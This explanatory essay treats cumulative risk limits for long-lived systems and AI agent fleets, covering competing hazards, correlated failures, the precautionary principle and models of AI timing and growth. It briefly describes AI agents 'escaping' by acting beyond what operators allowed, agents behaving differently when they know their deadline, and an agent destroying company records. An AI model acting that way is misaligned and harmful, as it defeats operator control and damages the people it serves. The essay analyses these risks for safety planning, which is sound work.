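Risk would have to fall very far on any view. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, its total hazard, the sum of its continuous risk rates over that time, can't exceed about 0.69. Two centuries at 20% risk each would account for 0.45 of that 0.69. The average risk over the remaining ten million centuries could then be no more than about 1 in 40 million per century, roughly 4,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of the natural risk alone.

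## Setting a risk limit for a finite lifetime

Few agents need to last a billion years. If a machine will work for 30 years, or a developer will replace an AI agent within months, it hardly matters whether failure is certain in the very long run. The owner can decide how much risk to accept over the agent's whole life, then work out how low its hazard must be or how long it may run.

### From a lifetime limit to a daily one

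Let L be the highest cumulative risk the owner will accept over T periods. If the hazard is a constant r, the survival probability (1 − r)ᵀ must be at least 1 − L, so the highest hazard allowed is

r = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/T)

When the limit on lifetime risk, L, is small, the allowed hazard is about L/T, where T is the length of the lifetime. A limit of 1% over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, allows a hazard of about one in a million per day. L/T is always slightly lower than the exact answer, so using it keeps the lifetime risk slightly below the limit.

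An owner who knows the hazard, r, can use the same equation to find how long an agent can run before its cumulative risk reaches the limit, L. This time is about L/r. With a hazard of 1 in 100,000 per day, an agent reaches a 1% cumulative risk after 1,005 days.

If the hazard changes from day to day, the limit in effect caps the total hazard over the lifetime. A new machine might have a hazard of 50 in a million on each of its first 100 days. Those days would use up half of a 1% limit, and over the remaining 9,900 days the hazard could average only about 0.5 in a million.

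Showing that an agent meets such a limit is much harder. By the rule of three, it would take three million days without failure. A record of 3,000 days without failure would only show that the hazard is below one in a thousand per day, and at that hazard the agent could run for only ten more days before reaching a 1% limit.

### When an agent can also end harmlessly

Many agents stop running before they fail. They finish their work, or their owners switch them off. Suppose that on each day an agent runs, it has a probability c of failing catastrophically and a probability g of ending harmlessly. It fails on the first day with probability c, on the second with probability (1 − c − g)c, and so on. These probabilities add up to a lifetime risk of

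c/(c + g)

If c is one in a million and g is one in a thousand, the agent runs for about 1,000 days on average, and its lifetime risk of catastrophe is about 0.1%.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a constant hazard makes failure certain, because here the hazard is constant only while the agent is running. Retired agents count as survivors but can no longer fail, so as more agents retire, the average hazard across all survivors falls towards zero, fast enough for its total over time to be finite.

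Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, uses this mathematics for AI agents that may try a task many times. Each attempt can end in approved completion, a safe stop, or an "escape", meaning an action with effects outside what the operator allowed. Otherwise the agent tries again. An escape need not be catastrophic, but the same formula applies to any ending that people want to avoid. By the end of period K, its probability is

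c/(c + g) × [1 − (1 − c − g)ᴷ]

Setting this equal to L and solving for K gives the longest run that stays within the limit, after rounding down:

K = ln(1 − L(c + g)/c) / ln(1 − c − g)

If L is at least c/(c + g), the agent can never exceed the limit, so it needs no deadline. The table shows the longest run when c is one in a million per day.

| Lifetime limit | No harmless endings | Harmless ending: one in a thousand per day |
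|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 days | 105 days |
| 0.05% | 500 days | 693 days |
| 0.09% | 900 days | 2,308 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 days | no deadline needed |

Harmless endings make little difference under the strictest limit, because few agents retire in their first 100 days. The risk over a short run therefore depends on the sizes of c and g, not just their ratio. The chance of an escape within ten attempts is about 9% if both are 1% per attempt and 45% if both are 10%, although the lifetime risk is one half in either case.

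The formula for K assumes that c and g stay the same whatever deadline the owner sets. Bouke warns that an agent may behave differently if it knows how many attempts remain, so rates measured under one deadline may not hold under another. The value of g also depends on the task. If the task is impossible, the agent can end harmlessly only if it gives up or someone stops it.

An average risk can hide a few agents that are much riskier than the rest. If one agent in 100 would never finish and nobody could switch it off, that agent would be certain to fail eventually, and the average lifetime risk would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Shutting agents down must also be safe. If one shutdown in 1,000 caused a catastrophe, the lifetime risk would double from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

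### Replacements and fleets

A low lifetime risk for each agent does not protect people who keep using new ones. A company might give an AI agent access to all its records, with a one-in-a-million chance each day that the agent destroys them beyond recovery and ruins the company. The company might retire each agent after about 1,000 days and immediately replace it with another that has the same daily risk.

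Each agent has about a 0.1% chance of ruining the company, but the company faces the same hazard every day, whichever agent is running. Its cumulative risk reaches 1% after 10,000 days and would reach 50% after about 1,900 years. Replacement would keep the total risk low only if the new agents were safer. If each had half the hazard of the one before, the company's risk over all time would be about 0.2%.

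Running many agents at once means reaching a risk limit sooner. With 1,000 independent agents, the company would reach a 1% risk in ten days instead of 27 years. To stay within 1% for 10,000 days, each agent's hazard would have to be about one in a billion per day.

However, the agents may not be independent. The table compares a single agent with three kinds of fleet, assuming the company always replaces retired agents and that any one agent could ruin the company. In the third row, there is a 10% chance that all the agents share a flaw that gives each an independent hazard of ten in a million per day. Without the flaw they are perfectly safe, so the average hazard per agent is still one in a million per day.

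| | 1 day | 1 year | 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 independent agents | 0.1% | 31% | 99.995% |
| 1,000 agents that may share a flaw | 0.1% | 9.7% | 10% |
| 1,000 agents that always fail together | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 1.0% |

Dependence makes backups less useful, but it lowers the company's risk here, because the company is ruined if even one agent fails. If each agent worked for a different company, dependence wouldn't change the expected number of ruined companies. Independent agents would ruin one company every 1,000 days on average, while agents that always failed together would ruin all 1,000 companies on the same day about every 2,700 years, which could destroy a whole industry.

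If the company started with 1,000 independent agents and never replaced any, the chance that at least one would eventually ruin it would be 63%. According to Bouke, however the agents' risks depend on each other, the combined risk is at least that of one agent and at most the sum of all their risks, which here means between 0.1% and 99.9%. A single agent with a deadline 1,000 times as long would still have a lifetime risk of at most 0.1%, because it would stop at its first harmless ending. Treating a fleet as one long-running agent can therefore greatly understate the danger.

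There are good reasons to doubt that copies of an AI agent act independently. METR's repeated runs agreed more often than independent runs would. Besides shared computers, Zhao mentions that some models generate output with almost no randomness, so copies given the same input may do the same thing.

### Refusing every risk of ruin

Setting a limit of 1% means accepting some risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues reject this for dangers that could destroy a whole system, such as humanity or life on Earth. Under their precautionary principle, anyone who proposes an action suspected of carrying such a risk must first show with near-certainty that it is safe. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which they believe could spread uncontrollably, but they accept small-scale nuclear power because they expect its accidents to stay local. They also accept the risk of crossing the road,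 because one person's death does not spread to everyone else.

One argument for refusing every risk of catastrophe is that "one-off" risks get repeated. Someone who approves a new 1% limit whenever the old one is used up will have accepted an even chance of ruin after about 69 approvals. This is a strong reason to count risks together, but it does not require refusing all of them. A total limit of 1% allows 100 risks of 1 in 10,000. Such a limit is hard to keep in practice, because people must refuse the next risk even after the first 100 have gone well, and they may lose count over several generations.

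Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But the harm is infinite only if what was destroyed would otherwise have had an infinite expected lifetime. A world that faces a constant risk of 0.1% per century from other causes can expect to last about 1,000 centuries, so destroying it would be an enormous but finite loss.

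Their examples also fit poorly with infinite harm. They write that an increase in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is not very worrying, but if the harm were infinite, any increase would outweigh every ordinary benefit. They could reply that such probabilities are practically zero, but they would then need to decide how small a probability must be to count as zero, which amounts to setting a risk limit.

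The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids every step that might cause harm forbids both. He thinks the principle seems useful only because people focus on some risks, often those of new technology, and overlook the rest.

Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein does not distinguish local harm from global ruin. This is a good reply when only one option could cause ruin. For example, banning a modified crop might cause serious local harm without endangering humanity. Taleb and colleagues compare citing famine in support of modified crops to urging poor people to play Russian roulette, and argue that better economic and agricultural policies could reduce hunger without the risk.

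Their reply is weaker when every option carries some risk of ruin. They prefer removing the cause of a danger to adding a new intervention, which might have unforeseen effects. That is sensible if people are causing the danger, but giving up a technology would not stop an asteroid. People would have to compare the risk of deflecting it with the risk of leaving it alone.

According to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the repetition argument applies to state risks, which continue over time, but not to a single transition risk, which gives no general reason to hurry or to wait. The argument also applies to a long series of transitions. If each new technology carried a 5% risk of ruin, the cumulative risk would pass 50% at the fourteenth technology.

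Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who will all die eventually without it. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds. If m₀ is the death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the lower rate with it, launching immediately raises life expectancy compared with never launching if the risk of killing everyone is below

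1 − m₁/m₀

This comes to about 97%. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Waiting for a safer launch may be better than either choice. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives an example in which launching today carries a 20% risk and safety work reduces that risk by 10% a year. The best delay is about eight months, because people keep dying while they wait. The best delay is longer for someone who cares only about humanity's chance of reaching a safe future. A similar calculation puts it at about 29 years if waiting exposes humanity to an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the rate in the Stern Review.

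The surgery comparison is therefore a good reply to the claim that inaction is safe, but it does not justify accepting a large risk to humanity. A patient who dies in surgery loses only their own future, whereas extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom leaves those generations' interests for later work and acknowledges that a complete answer would need to include other important factors.

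### Whether to continue for one more period

Running an agent for another period is worthwhile to its owner if the benefit exceeds the hazard for that period multiplied by what a catastrophe would destroy. If a catastrophe would destroy a company worth $100 million and the agent's hazard is one in a million per day, the expected loss is $100 a day, so the agent's daily benefit to the company has to exceed $100.

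*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies this rule to AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction. Society should keep using the AI as long as the extra growth rate is at least the annual extinction risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about six for the average American today. If AI adds 10% growth a year and carries a 1% annual risk, the rule requires 6% extra growth, so using it is worthwhile. If the risk is 2%, the rule requires 12%, and society should stop immediately.

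Even if the hazard stays at 1%, society should eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption as people grow richer. With 10% growth, it should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The timing again depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks.

| γ | Years of using AI | Increase in consumption | Cumulative risk of extinction |
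|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The table shows that the acceptable cumulative risk can vary more than tenfold depending on how people value consumption, even if everyone agrees about the danger. It is not a forecast, since Jones describes the risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". Jones also finds that people might accept much larger risks if AI reduced ordinary mortality, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption.

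In his model, society keeps the higher consumption permanently if it survives. Lengthening the future therefore increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the decision stays the same. This is another objection to Taleb and colleagues' claim that benefits must be finite while the harm of ruin is infinite. If the harm is infinite because it lasts forever, a permanent benefit can be infinite for the same reason.

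The rule does not replace a limit on cumulative risk. If the company ran 1,000 independent agents, each worth $150 a day, every agent would be worth more than its expected daily loss of about $100, but the company would have a 31% chance of ruin within a year. Owners who find that unacceptable must either count ruin as a loss of more than $100 million or set a separate limit.

Applying the rule to one period at a time can also lead an owner to stop too early, because it leaves out the benefit of the safer periods that a dangerous period makes possible. Suppose a new machine earns $500 a day and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 million loss on its first day, then a one-in-a-million chance on each later day. On the first day the expected loss is $100,000, far more than the machine earns. After that, it earns about $400 a day more than its expected loss, so starting it is worthwhile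 if the owner expects to run it for more than about 250 days.
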